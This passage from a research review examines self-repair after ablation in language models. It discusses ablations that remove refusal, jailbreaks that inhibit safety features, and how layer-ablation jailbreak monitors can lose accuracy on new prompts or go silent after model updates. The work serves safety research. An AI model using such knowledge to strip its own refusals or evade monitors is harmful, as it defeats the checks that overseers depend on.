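Skipping a whole layer removes the outputs of thousands of neurons and several heads at once, so no single dose describes it. The removed vector is still the layer's output on a particular prompt, and its size and direction vary between prompts. Later components can therefore compensate by different amounts even though their weights are fixed. A difference between two prompts' layer-importance profiles does not show that the prompts use different circuits, or that a backup switched on for only one of them. A classifier could still use the difference if it is consistent within each class.

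Ahmad and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when researchers ablate the direction in a model's vectors that controls refusal. Counterbalancing effects already present in the model might then restore part of the refusal. The team has not tested this.

### Uses in an undamaged model

If couplings that look like repair are present all the time, they may have another function, such as restraining overconfident predictions. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of the layer-10 head, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They suggest that such heads form because extra confidence helps little when a prediction is right but is heavily penalized when it is wrong. The heads may instead form to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily.

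Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in the indirect-object task. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the other name peaked before the last layer and then fell. In the two largest, which also had less suppression, the lead was highest at the end. In the models they could follow through training, the early peak and the suppression broadly developed together. This fits the idea that suppression corrects an overshoot, but it is only a correlation, and the overshoot disappeared when they instead compared the right name with the average of all other tokens.

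Another possible use is coping with damaged input, such as misspelled or missing words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models exclusively on clean number sequences, then replaced some of the numbers in new sequences. The 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly half the time with 40% of the positions corrupted. After further training on sequences with half the positions corrupted, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted and lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences.

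To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck restored clean activations at individual positions. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position that makes the prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions in English. The output responded nearly linearly to the corruption when recovery succeeded, and much less linearly when it failed. This resembles the dose results, where the response is linear only for moderate disturbances, but the two studies measured different things.

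The experiments show that a model can tolerate damage without any training on damaged data, but not that self-repair is responsible. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as related to, but distinct from, repair after an ablation, and they did not test whether suppressors or backup heads take part. In the small model, disabling all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average. The recovery may be mostly passive, since the rule behind a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 can still be inferred when one number is wrong.

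## Do harmful and benign prompts trigger different amounts of compensation?

A limited literature search found no study that measures self-repair on matched harmful and benign prompts. Such a study would take pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful, ablate the same layer in both, and compare how much of the lost direct effect later components restore. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from refusal experiments that used only harmful prompts, ablated parts smaller than a layer, or counted refusals without measuring logits.

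The closest design is in Chowdhury, Chang and Li's *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). They wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but no harmful aim. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced one component's output and let the rest of the model react. To test whether a chosen later component's reaction mattered, they repeated the replacement while holding that component at its original output. This changed the result no more than holding random or neighbouring components fixed.

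This null result provides little evidence about self-repair. Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to trace how role-play instructions take effect, so they took their replacement outputs from the same request with part of the role-play text removed. They tested a few later components in one model and counted how many answers changed, but compensation could double or halve the effect on a logit without changing any answer. In these tests, they used the benign requests only to check that the model still gave useful answers.

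### Layer skipping in 2023

*Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2023) compares the effects of skipping layers on unmatched benign, plainly harmful and adversarial prompts, with 25 of each. The adversarial prompts were harmful requests with a suffix that made the model comply. The model was Llama-2-13B, and Zhao and colleagues skipped each of its 40 layers except the first. They numbered the layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

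The table summarises their example answers. The numbers are the scores they give for the refusals to the harmful prompt.

| Prompt | Layer 1 skipped | Layer 3 skipped | Layer 20 skipped | Layer 39 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (which planet is largest?) | Correct answer | Refusal | Correct answer | Wrong answer (Earth) |
| Plainly harmful | Refusal, 0.998 | Refusal, 0.374 | Refusal, 0.990 | Refusal, 0.992 |
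| Adversarial | Refusal | Fragments of code | Compliance | Incoherent text |

The model still refused the harmful prompt when any one of these layers was skipped, although skipping layer 3 made the refusal much less certain. Layer 3 also dominated the profiles of harmful prompts in general. The profiles' kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest, averaged 35.6 for harmful prompts, 6.6 for benign ones and 3.2 for adversarial ones. The maximum for 39 values is about 37, reached when one value differs and all the others are equal. Zhao and colleagues concluded that layer 3 detects whether a prompt is harmful and that adversarial prompts work by avoiding this detection.

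The model's confidence is a simpler explanation than compensation for why the harmful profile is flat at every layer except layer 3. The paper calls its scores logits, but they run from 0 to 1, so they are presumably probabilities. The intact model refused the harmful prompts with a probability of about 0.99, and so close to 1, even a large change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), barely changes the probability. For example, a drop in probability from 0.998 to 0.990 is a drop in log-odds from 6.2 to 4.6. The same drop in log-odds would take a probability of 0.5 down to 0.17. Many layers could therefore have contributed to the refusal without showing up in the profile.

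The role of layer 3 is also uncertain. Skipping it made the model refuse a question about planets, which would not have happened if the layer simply promoted refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified the question as harmful without this layer. But every test included Llama 2's system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, and the damaged model may just have defaulted to that instruction.

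Layer 1 was the most influential layer in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. Skipping it produced strings of zeros or ones on both benign and harmful prompts. A layer that every answer depends on can dominate a profile even if it has no special role in detecting harm.

No single layer stood out for the adversarial prompts, which fits the wider spread that LLMScan later found for jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of a standout layer to complex interactions among layers. However, the scores in their adversarial examples were between 0.36 and 0.57, where probabilities shift more easily than they do near 0 or 1, so some of the contrast with harmful prompts may come from measuring on a probability scale.

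### Refusals that survive an ablation

The best evidence that an ablation can activate backups for refusal comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for sets of features whose joint removal turned a refusal into compliance.

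Some of the features in these sets, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which refusal disappeared fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. They propose that removing the active features allowed the inactive ones to switch on and preserve the refusal. When they checked this in Llama, 74% of the inactive features did become active.

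They did not test whether ablation also activates dormant features on benign prompts, but the Llama results suggest that much of the effect would occur there too. About 97% of the dormant features that became active in Llama did so at the marker that opens the text. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, and nothing precedes this marker, so its vector is the same whatever the user asks. Ablating the same features on a benign prompt should therefore activate the same dormant features at that marker. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens, so some of them may have responded to the request itself.

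The exact counts also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite work in which two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

After ablation, a model can also keep refusing in different words. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) identified 50 of the more than 350,000 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B that strongly influence how a refusal opens. Ablating these 50 neurons changed the form of 80% of the model's answers to 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, and in 96 the answer became hedged or unclear. The model complied with only three requests, adding a disclaimer each time.

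The same ablation appeared far more damaging on a smaller set of prompts, where 12 of 14 refusals "flipped" to compliance. The most likely reason is that the smaller test counted any answer without a stock refusal as compliance. Checking only for the refusal phrase can therefore make neurons appear to have a large effect even if they rarely determine whether the model helps.

Other attempts to find one essential component have mostly failed. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that swapping a full layer in Qwen2.5-7B changed the model's behaviour, but swapping only the layer's attention or MLP part, or a single attention head, did not. No single head restored refusal in any of the model families tested. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise finds no single head or attention layer specifically necessary for refusal.

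A July 2026 forum experiment on Llama-3.1-8B seems to support the same conclusion. Intervening on the refusal signal at every layer removed nearly all refusals, and sparing the layer with the strongest individual effect made almost no difference. The experimenter took this to mean that refusal is redundant across layers. However, the residual stream carries a layer's output forward, so the intervention at the next layer would have erased much of what the spared layer wrote. We therefore can't tell from this result whether refusal would survive the loss of that layer alone.

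### Evidence for localisation

In some experiments, the effect of an intervention depends heavily on its depth. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* includes a test of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. Erasing the harm signal at the layer where it grew fastest reduced the refusal rate from 94.5% to 61.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.0% to 58.5% in OLMo2-7B. Erasing it at an early or late layer reduced the rate by only 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

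This is good evidence that the signal in the middle of the model influences refusal. But that signal builds up over all the earlier layers, and skipping one layer would remove only what that layer adds. Most refusals also persisted after the intervention, even at the most sensitive depth.

The weaker effects elsewhere have several possible explanations. Later layers may write the harm signal again after an early intervention. They might have done so anyway, or they might be responding to its loss, which would be self-repair. A late intervention may come after the signal has already influenced the components that produce the refusal.

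In their 2025 systematisation, Zhao and colleagues intervened on groups of layers in Llama-2-7B. The table shows how often the model complied with prompts it had refused when they switched off safety-related neurons and when they shifted its internal vectors towards those of benign prompts.

| Layers affected | Neurons switched off | Vectors shifted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
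| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

The neuron results support the conclusion that early-to-middle layers matter most for safety, since switching off neurons in the late group did almost nothing. The other intervention ended more than half of the refusals at any depth, so its effect was much less localised.

The neuron results are also weak evidence of redundancy. The individual effects of the three layer groups add up to 19.2%, less than half the effect of intervening on all layers at once. The 11 layers outside the groups may account for the difference, or neurons in different groups may compensate for each other. Zhao and colleagues infer from a separate comparison that the neurons overlap in function. Switching off the safety-related neurons in all layers ended 47–58% of refusals in the three models they tested, while removing whole layers ended 91–93%.

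Layer 2 belonged to a run of layers whose removal ended refusal on about 76% of harmful prompts, while layers after the 13th scored close to zero. These scores locate the important layers only roughly. Any such run raises the score of every layer in it, so unimportant layers next to an essential one can also score highly.

Individual features can matter even more. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tested features from networks that imitate a model's MLP layers. Switching off a single feature ended up to 82.5% of the refusals where it was active. That figure is the highest among features chosen for being more active on refused prompts than on benign ones.

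Results from Gemma-2-2B suggest how refusal can be both localised and distributed. The features with the largest effects were specialised, such as one that responds to requests for confidential information. A feature that covered nearly every kind of harm had the smallest effect of the ten interpreted. A model may therefore rely on one feature to refuse a particular kind of request while having several that cover harm in general. If so, redundancy would vary with the topic of the prompt, and an average over all harmful prompts would hide this variation.

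### Redundancy without self-repair

A refusal can also survive an ablation without self-repair, if the remaining components already contributed enough to produce it. Liu and colleagues come closest to distinguishing this from self-repair on harmful prompts. They used a refusal margin, the average logit of words that typically open a refusal minus the average logit of words that open a compliant answer. For 16 harmful prompts, they summed the ablated neurons' direct effects on this margin and compared the sum with the measured total effect. The repair fractions below follow from their averages.

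| Model | Neurons ablated | Total effect / direct effect | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 | 1.06 | −6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,000 | 1.08 | −8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 1.11 | −11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 1.22 | −22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,000 | 1.37 | −37% |

The negative fractions mean that later changes added to the damage. With 50 neurons missing, Qwen showed almost no net repair, yet it complied with only three of the 520 requests in the larger test. Its other components must already have been enough to keep it safe, so the model had redundancy without net self-repair.

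This doesn't rule out self-repair elsewhere in the model. The 50 neurons in Qwen are all in the last fifth of the layers, which leaves few later components that could compensate. Repair and breakage may also have cancelled out. The sum of direct effects is exact only before the final normalisation, so the comparison leaves out any repair by rescaling. Without the same figures for benign prompts, we can't tell whether a repair fraction of 2% is unusual.

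The dormant features are better evidence of self-repair in the strict sense, because they switched on after the ablation. But Prakash and colleagues measured the result by whether the model complied, so their work gives no repair fraction. The two studies also ablated very different things, and neither shows how removing a whole layer affects the components after it.

### Jailbreaks may inhibit safety features

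Evidence from plainly harmful prompts may not apply to jailbreaks, which can change a model's internal state before any ablation. Swain and Dutta compared refused requests with reworded versions that succeeded as jailbreaks, tracking ten safety-related features in each of three models. The jailbreaks increased the inhibition on the top-ranked features, typically by a factor of two to four, and reduced those features' activation by up to 80%.

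Under the jailbreak, 20 of the 30 features became less active and 10 became more active. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose removal ended the most refusals became 16% more active.

Swain and Dutta also found some causal evidence. When they strengthened the inhibition without changing the prompt, up to 29% of refusals turned into compliance, compared with 5% when they amplified random features. Weakening the inhibition on a successful jailbreak, or restoring a single safety feature, rarely brought the refusal back, so several features must be involved.

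Chowdhury and colleagues found something similar in role-play jailbreaks. They measured the difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and benign requests, with and without the role-play text. On a scale where 1 is the strength of the difference without role-play, successful jailbreaks scored 0.75–0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was 0.26–0.30. The model continued to represent the harmfulness of the request, but less of that information was present where the answer began.

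An invented example shows how this might affect a profile. Suppose a component in layer 20 adds 2.0 to the refusal margin on a plainly harmful prompt. On a jailbreak version of the prompt, a component in layer 12 inhibits the layer 20 component, which then adds only 0.4. The layer 12 component has no direct effect on the margin.

| Layer skipped | Total effect, plainly harmful | Total effect, jailbreak |
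|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 (safety component) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Layer 12 (inhibitor) | 0 | −1.6 |

On the jailbreak, skipping layer 20 removes less, which leaves less for later components to repair. Skipping layer 12 stops it from suppressing the safety component and makes refusal more likely. The formula for self-repair (direct effect minus total effect) would give 1.6 for layer 12, even though the ablation removed no direct effect. A repair fraction would be undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

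Release from inhibition might explain why the model refused an adversarial prompt when Zhao and colleagues skipped layer 1. But skipping the layer could also have prevented the model from processing the attack's unusual suffix, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Other differences between the prompts

Harmful and benign prompts could also differ in total effect for reasons unrelated to compensation, the simplest being prompt length. Skipping a layer removes its output at every token, so a 60-token jailbreak loses three times as many outputs as a 20-token question, and attention heads in later layers can attend to more altered tokens.

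Prompt format often varies too. The example prompts in the 2023 study were a short factual question and an instruction to write a program. In the main role-play comparisons by Chowdhury and colleagues, adding the role-play text to prompts for Llama and Qwen also meant dropping the system message, which might explain some of the change in refusal.

Attacks that use gibberish suffixes have very high perplexity. If an ablated model's later layers behave erratically on these prompts, the cause might be the missing layer or the unfamiliar text. Fluent jailbreaks avoid this problem, but they tend to be longer and more elaborately structured than ordinary requests.

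The choice of token matters as much as the choice of prompt. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different token to represent refusal, only 30% of the neurons they identified were the same. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating a refusal direction near the end of Gemma-2-9B changed refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" into warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". In such a case, the logit of "I" could fall sharply while the model still declined to help. On a benign prompt, "I" might just as well start a helpful answer.

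Different types of refusal can develop at different depths. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* separates two refusal directions in the same model. One had almost no effect on harmful prompts at layer 9 but a clear effect by layer 20. The other, which affected self-referential prompts, already had a moderate effect at layer 9. Researchers who mix types of refusal in a comparison could mistake this difference in depth for a difference in compensation.

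Ablation can have the opposite effect for some kinds of harm. After Liu and colleagues ablated the 50 neurons, 7 of 17 answers about suicide changed from unclear to a refusal. The harmful and benign prompt sets therefore need the same mix of topics, and each topic needs separate analysis.

Confidence probably distorted the 2023 results, and it is harder to match because models are usually more certain about refusing an openly harmful request than about how to begin an ordinary answer. Measuring logits instead of probabilities removes the ceiling but not the difference in certainty. The strength of the ablation also varies. Ahmad and colleagues showed that the same replacement removes more of the signal on some prompts than on others.

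### A direct test

A direct test could begin with matched pairs like those of Chowdhury and colleagues, with similar token counts and perplexity and the same system prompt. Each request would need a harmful and a benign version, each written with and without the same jailbreak-style wording. The benign version with jailbreak-style wording is essential because it separates the effect of the wording from the effect of harm. Someone who did not write the pairs should check them, because in the original set one supposedly benign request was still harmful and another was malformed.

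The analysis should also record whether the model refuses each prompt, because harm and refusal would otherwise be confounded in the plain prompts. Benign requests that the model wrongly refuses and harmful ones that it answers would help separate the two.

The experiment could measure the refusal margin, M, at the first token of the answer. Liu and colleagues tested three model families and found that the sign of this margin correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 94–100% of harmful prompts. The experiment would need a similar check on benign prompts, and the list of refusal openers should include warnings as well as apologies.

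For each layer, the researchers would calculate one direct effect and two total effects:

D = M (intact) − M (layer ablated, later components and σ frozen)

T₁ = M (intact) − M (layer ablated, later components free, σ frozen)

T₂ = M (intact) − M (layer ablated, later components and σ free)

Here σ is the divisor in the final normalisation. Repair by later components is D − T₁, and repair by rescaling is T₁ − T₂. Rescaling could differ between harmful and benign prompts simply because their vectors differ in length. Only the final normalisation should be frozen, because the normalising steps inside later layers are part of how those layers react.

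Compensation on harmful and benign prompts could be compared using two versions of the ablation. The first would skip the layer, as a monitor does, to measure the compensation that occurs during monitoring. The second would subtract the same vector from the residual stream on both prompts, scaled so that the direct effect on the margin was equal, at several strengths. If later components restored more of the lost margin on harmful prompts in the second version, unequal ablation strength could not explain the difference.

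The results should include both the amount of repair and the repair fraction, because the two can differ. The table shows two invented cases for one layer, with σ frozen.

| Case | Prompt | Direct effect | Total effect | Repair | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 1 | Benign | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 2 | Harmful | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 2 | Benign | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60% |

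In case 1, the harmful prompt receives four times as much repair as the benign one, but only because it lost four times as much. In case 2, later components restore a larger share of the loss on the harmful prompt, and the total effect is the same for both prompts. A layer-importance profile would show a difference between the prompts only in case 1.

Since fractions are unstable when the direct effect is small, the main analysis could fit a line to the amounts of repair for each layer:

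repair = a + bD + cH + e(H × D)

H is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The coefficient b is the rate of repair on benign prompts, and b + e is the rate on harmful ones, so a value of e reliably different from zero would mean that the rate depends on the type of prompt. The coefficient c would capture any difference between the two types that does not depend on the size of the direct effect. Fitting the line separately to prompts with and without the jailbreak wording would show whether the wording changes the result.

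Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies widely between prompts, so the test would need hundreds of pairs and several models. It would still take fairly little computation. The intact run gives the direct effects, and each run with a skipped layer gives both total effects, so a 32-layer model needs 33 runs per prompt, the same as for an ordinary profile. The layer-skipping part would take 66,000 runs for four versions of 500 requests. No run would have to generate a harmful answer, because the margin is available before the model writes its first token.

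## When does compensation make a monitor fail, and when is it harmless?

Whether compensation harms a monitor depends mainly on whether it shrinks the measured effects of harmful and benign prompts in the same proportion. A simple model of one layer makes this precise. Let d be the layer's direct effect on a logit, ρ the repair fraction, and e the total effect that the monitor records:

e = (1 − ρ)d

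For a single prompt, the equation only restates the definition of the repair fraction. The simplified model uses the same ρ for a whole class of prompts and ignores breakage. In this model, a layer with no direct effect has no total effect, but the early layers of real models have large total effects that come almost entirely through later layers.

### A worked example

Suppose d follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 for harmful prompts and 1 for benign ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. (All of these numbers are invented.) For two normal distributions,

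AUC = Φ(difference between the means / √(sum of the variances))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Without any repair, the AUC is Φ(1 / √0.5) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

The table shows how repair changes this. In two rows, the measured effect also includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which repair does not shrink.

| Repair, harmful | Repair, benign | Noise | Mean effect, harmful | Mean effect, benign | AUC |
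|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | None | 0.8 | 0.2 | Above 0.99 |

A constant repair fraction of 0.7 multiplies every effect by 0.3. The gap between the classes and the spread within each class shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

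Noise changes this because it stays the same size while the signal shrinks. Noise here means anything else that moves the logit from prompt to prompt, such as the choice of opening word or breakage in later layers. It is not ordinary measurement error, since skipping a layer is deterministic. A monitor records many layers, so it can average some of the noise away. If four layers behaved like the one in the fourth row and their noise were independent, adding their effects would raise the AUC from 0.74 to 0.90. The gain would be smaller if the same quirk of a prompt disturbed several layers at once.

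In the fifth row, later components restore more of the loss on harmful prompts, which exactly cancels the difference in direct effects. The direct effect is twice as large for harmful prompts, so the difference cancels whenever their unrepaired share is half as large. The spread of effects is still twice as wide for benign prompts, so a classifier that scored prompts by how close their effects were to 0.4 would reach an AUC of 0.70. If repair went further, to 0.9 for harmful prompts and 0.6 for benign ones, benign prompts would usually have the larger effects, and the AUC for effect size would fall to 0.17.

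In the last row, repair is stronger on benign prompts. The monitor then does better than it would without repair, because the difference in repair adds to the difference in direct effects.

Repair can also make a monitor less accurate when its average strength is the same for both classes, because Rushing and Nanda found that it varies widely from token to token. If ρ has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both classes, and varies independently of d, the AUC falls to about 0.72 even without noise.

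### Explaining a layer and predicting danger

Compensation can make a layer-ablation profile misleading as an explanation of what each layer does without harming a classifier that uses the profile to predict danger. Suppose layer A has a direct effect of 2 and later components repair 80% of it, while layer B has a direct effect of 1 and they repair 10%. The profile contains 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. An engineer who took these numbers as the layers' contributions would wrongly conclude that B did more than A, and might retrain or remove A in the belief that it hardly mattered. The classifier would lose no accuracy as long as the same pattern appeared on new prompts of the same kind.

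A high AUC is therefore poor evidence for any explanation of what the layers do. LLMScan's near-perfect scores could occur with no repair, with constant repair, or with repair that differs between the classes and produces the signal.

Correcting for repair also doesn't necessarily improve detection. If an operator could replace total effects with direct effects, the AUC would rise from 0.50 to 0.92 in the fifth row but fall from above 0.99 to 0.92 in the last row. Which row is closer to a real monitor depends on how repair differs between harmful and benign prompts, and apparently no one has measured this.

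### The case for relying on a stable pattern

Someone defending these monitors could reply that none of this matters to a trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues assume only that normal behaviour and misbehaviour have different profiles. The classifier learns whatever difference exists, even if repair creates it or reverses the ranking, and it can do so without anyone knowing ρ.

The reply is right about prompts that resemble the training data, processed by the same model, but it depends on compensation staying the same. The repair fractions depend on the model's later components and on the input, so new kinds of prompt, model updates and new safety training could all change them. There is little direct evidence about how ablation profiles hold up under such changes. The average F1 of Zhao and colleagues' layer detector barely fell on two new attacks, though both closely resembled the old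 ones. Most of the other evidence comes from detectors that examine a model's internal vectors without ablating anything.

### New kinds of prompt

A detector based on entropy gives the clearest warning. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) applies the model's unembedding matrix directly to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get rough next-token probabilities at each position in the prompt. It then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. Its best-scoring feature for Llama and Qwen, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

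The table shows the average AUC of this feature at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The harmful prompts came from the same three datasets throughout. The usual benign prompts came from UltraChat and WildJailbreak, and the hard ones from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with benign ones on similar themes.

| Model | Usual benign prompts | Hard benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
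| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUC of 0.348 is worse than chance. With the original direction, a hard benign prompt ranked above a harmful one in about 65% of pairs. For Llama on StrongREJECT, one of the harmful datasets, the AUC was only 0.090.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the feature captures the prompt's structure, not its harmfulness. One benign prompt that scored like a harmful one asked how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Some of the others have debatable labels, such as a request for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, but debatable labels can't explain the whole fall in AUC. If every benign prompt were really harmful, the two classes would look alike and the AUC would be near 0.5, not 0.35.

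It is less clear which property of the prompts the feature responds to. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to structure in their main text, but also point to sensitive topics in their appendix. They leave a comparison with simple measures of length, wording and topic to future work. In Llama, the AUC on the usual benign prompts was already 0.931 at layer 4, which would fit a surface-level cue in the text. The feature probably wasn't detecting refusal in the Llama and Gemma models, because they were base versions without refusal training.

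This detector's failure shows that an internal measurement with an average AUC of 0.94 across six pairs of datasets can depend on the choice of benign prompts. Ablation profiles may not fail in the same way, because this detector performs no ablation and its profile runs along the prompt's tokens at one layer rather than across layers. LLMScan's results could also depend on the choice of benign prompts, because attack wording coincides with the label in its jailbreak tests.

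Nikolenko and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic, not a failure, because most benign prompts in deployment are routine requests. That is reasonable for estimating the overall false-alarm rate, but less reassuring for users who ask about medicine, crime or security for legitimate reasons, since their prompts would trigger many of the false alarms.

### Profiles across layers

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, studied profiles that do run across layers, again without ablation. At each layer, they measured how far the vector of the prompt's last token lay on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. They drew the boundary in three ways: from the average safe and unsafe vectors, from the nearest training examples, and from a fitted linear classifier. Another classifier took 39 summaries of the three resulting profiles as input. The experiments covered seven safety benchmarks and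 nine models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The table compares the full detector with a version that uses only the distances to the class averages. In the middle two rows, the detector was trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The last row gives the share of unsafe prompts caught when 5% of safe prompts trigger an alarm.

| Test | Full detector | Class averages only |
|---|---|---|
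| Same seven benchmarks, AUC | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Unseen benchmark, average AUC | 0.898 | 0.874 |
| Unseen benchmark, three hardest, AUC | 0.821 | 0.837 |
| Unseen benchmark, three hardest, share caught | 29% | 38% |

The full detector is much better on the training benchmarks and slightly worse on the hardest unseen ones. Sim and Park attribute this to the fitted boundaries. On the training benchmarks, the boundaries separated the classes about 2.6 times as strongly as the class averages did. On the three hardest unseen benchmarks, the boundaries kept only 31% of that separation, while the class averages kept more than 90% of theirs.

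AUC also understates how many detections an operator would lose on unfamiliar data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the full detector caught 75% of unsafe prompts on familiar benchmarks and 29% on the hardest unseen ones.

The detectors built on layer ablation use multilayer perceptrons, which can fit finer details than a linear boundary. If the same trade-off applies to them, part of their accuracy on held-out prompts from a familiar dataset would not carry over to a new one, even if harmful and benign prompts still produced different profiles. A simpler classifier, such as one that compares a profile with the average harmful and benign profiles, might be less accurate on the familiar dataset but stay accurate for longer in deployment.

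### Updates to the model

An update can break a monitor's alarm without changing its AUC. In the worked example, suppose the operator trains the monitor when the repair fraction is 0.7 for all prompts and sets the alarm threshold at 0.45, halfway between the two means. An update then changes the repair fraction by the same amount for every prompt.

| Repair fraction after the update | AUC | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
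|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 99% | 69% |
| 0.7 (no change) | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 2% | Almost none |

If a model update reduces self-repair, every measured effect gets larger and the monitor raises many false alarms. An update that increases self-repair is more dangerous, because the monitor stops raising alarms and this looks the same as an absence of attacks. The operator can fix either problem by running ordinary prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold, but only after noticing the change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem in probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors.

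Some updates change more than the scale of the signal. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on several open models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes. Most probes still worked after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes that distinguish refusal from compliance were comparatively stable.

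That last result gives the defenders some support, since a jailbreak monitor may mostly be detecting refusal and compliance. But an update can disturb an ablation profile in more ways than it can disturb a probe. The probe needs only the vector at its own layer to stay recognisable, while the profile also depends on how every later layer reacts when that vector changes. On the other hand, a profile of logit changes doesn't depend on the direction in which a layer stores information, so it might survive an internal rotation that would make a probe fail. Comparing the two on the same set of updates would show which is more robust to them.

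*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also shift the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. In a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on medical data, strengthening the original model's direction at the new layer reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%, so the old direction still worked there. Such a shift could make a classifier with 32 fixed inputs less accurate, because it would have learned to detect a peak at the old layer.

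Duan recommends checking monitors after every fine-tuning by default and finds that features known before deployment can predict which monitors will degrade. To repair them, Duan suggests realigning the probe with the updated model, which requires no new labels. An operator could retrain an ablation monitor as routinely, but would need current examples of successful jailbreaks, which become harder to collect as models get safer.

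### Training that spreads refusal over more components

Some safety training deliberately makes refusal survive the loss of a component. This could change the very property that an ablation monitor measures.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly their output pointed along the refusal direction. Disabling the top 50 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads was enough to make it answer harmful requests. They then fine-tuned four models on refusals while randomly disabling half of the heads, so that no small group could produce refusals on its own. Afterwards, the share of harmful answers rose much more slowly as they disabled more heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. For one version of AutoDAN, the share of harmful answers fell from 71% to zero in Llama-2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen-2. The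 main comparison is with the original models, so it doesn't separate the effect of disabling heads during training from that of the extra refusal training.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included that kind of control in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway. When the direction was removed from an ordinary Llama-3-8B, 92.5% of attacks succeeded. Standard refusal training on the same data reduced this only to 83.5%, while DeepRefusal reduced it to 0.2%. DeepRefusal protected Llama-2-7B less well, and 36.9% of such attacks succeeded.

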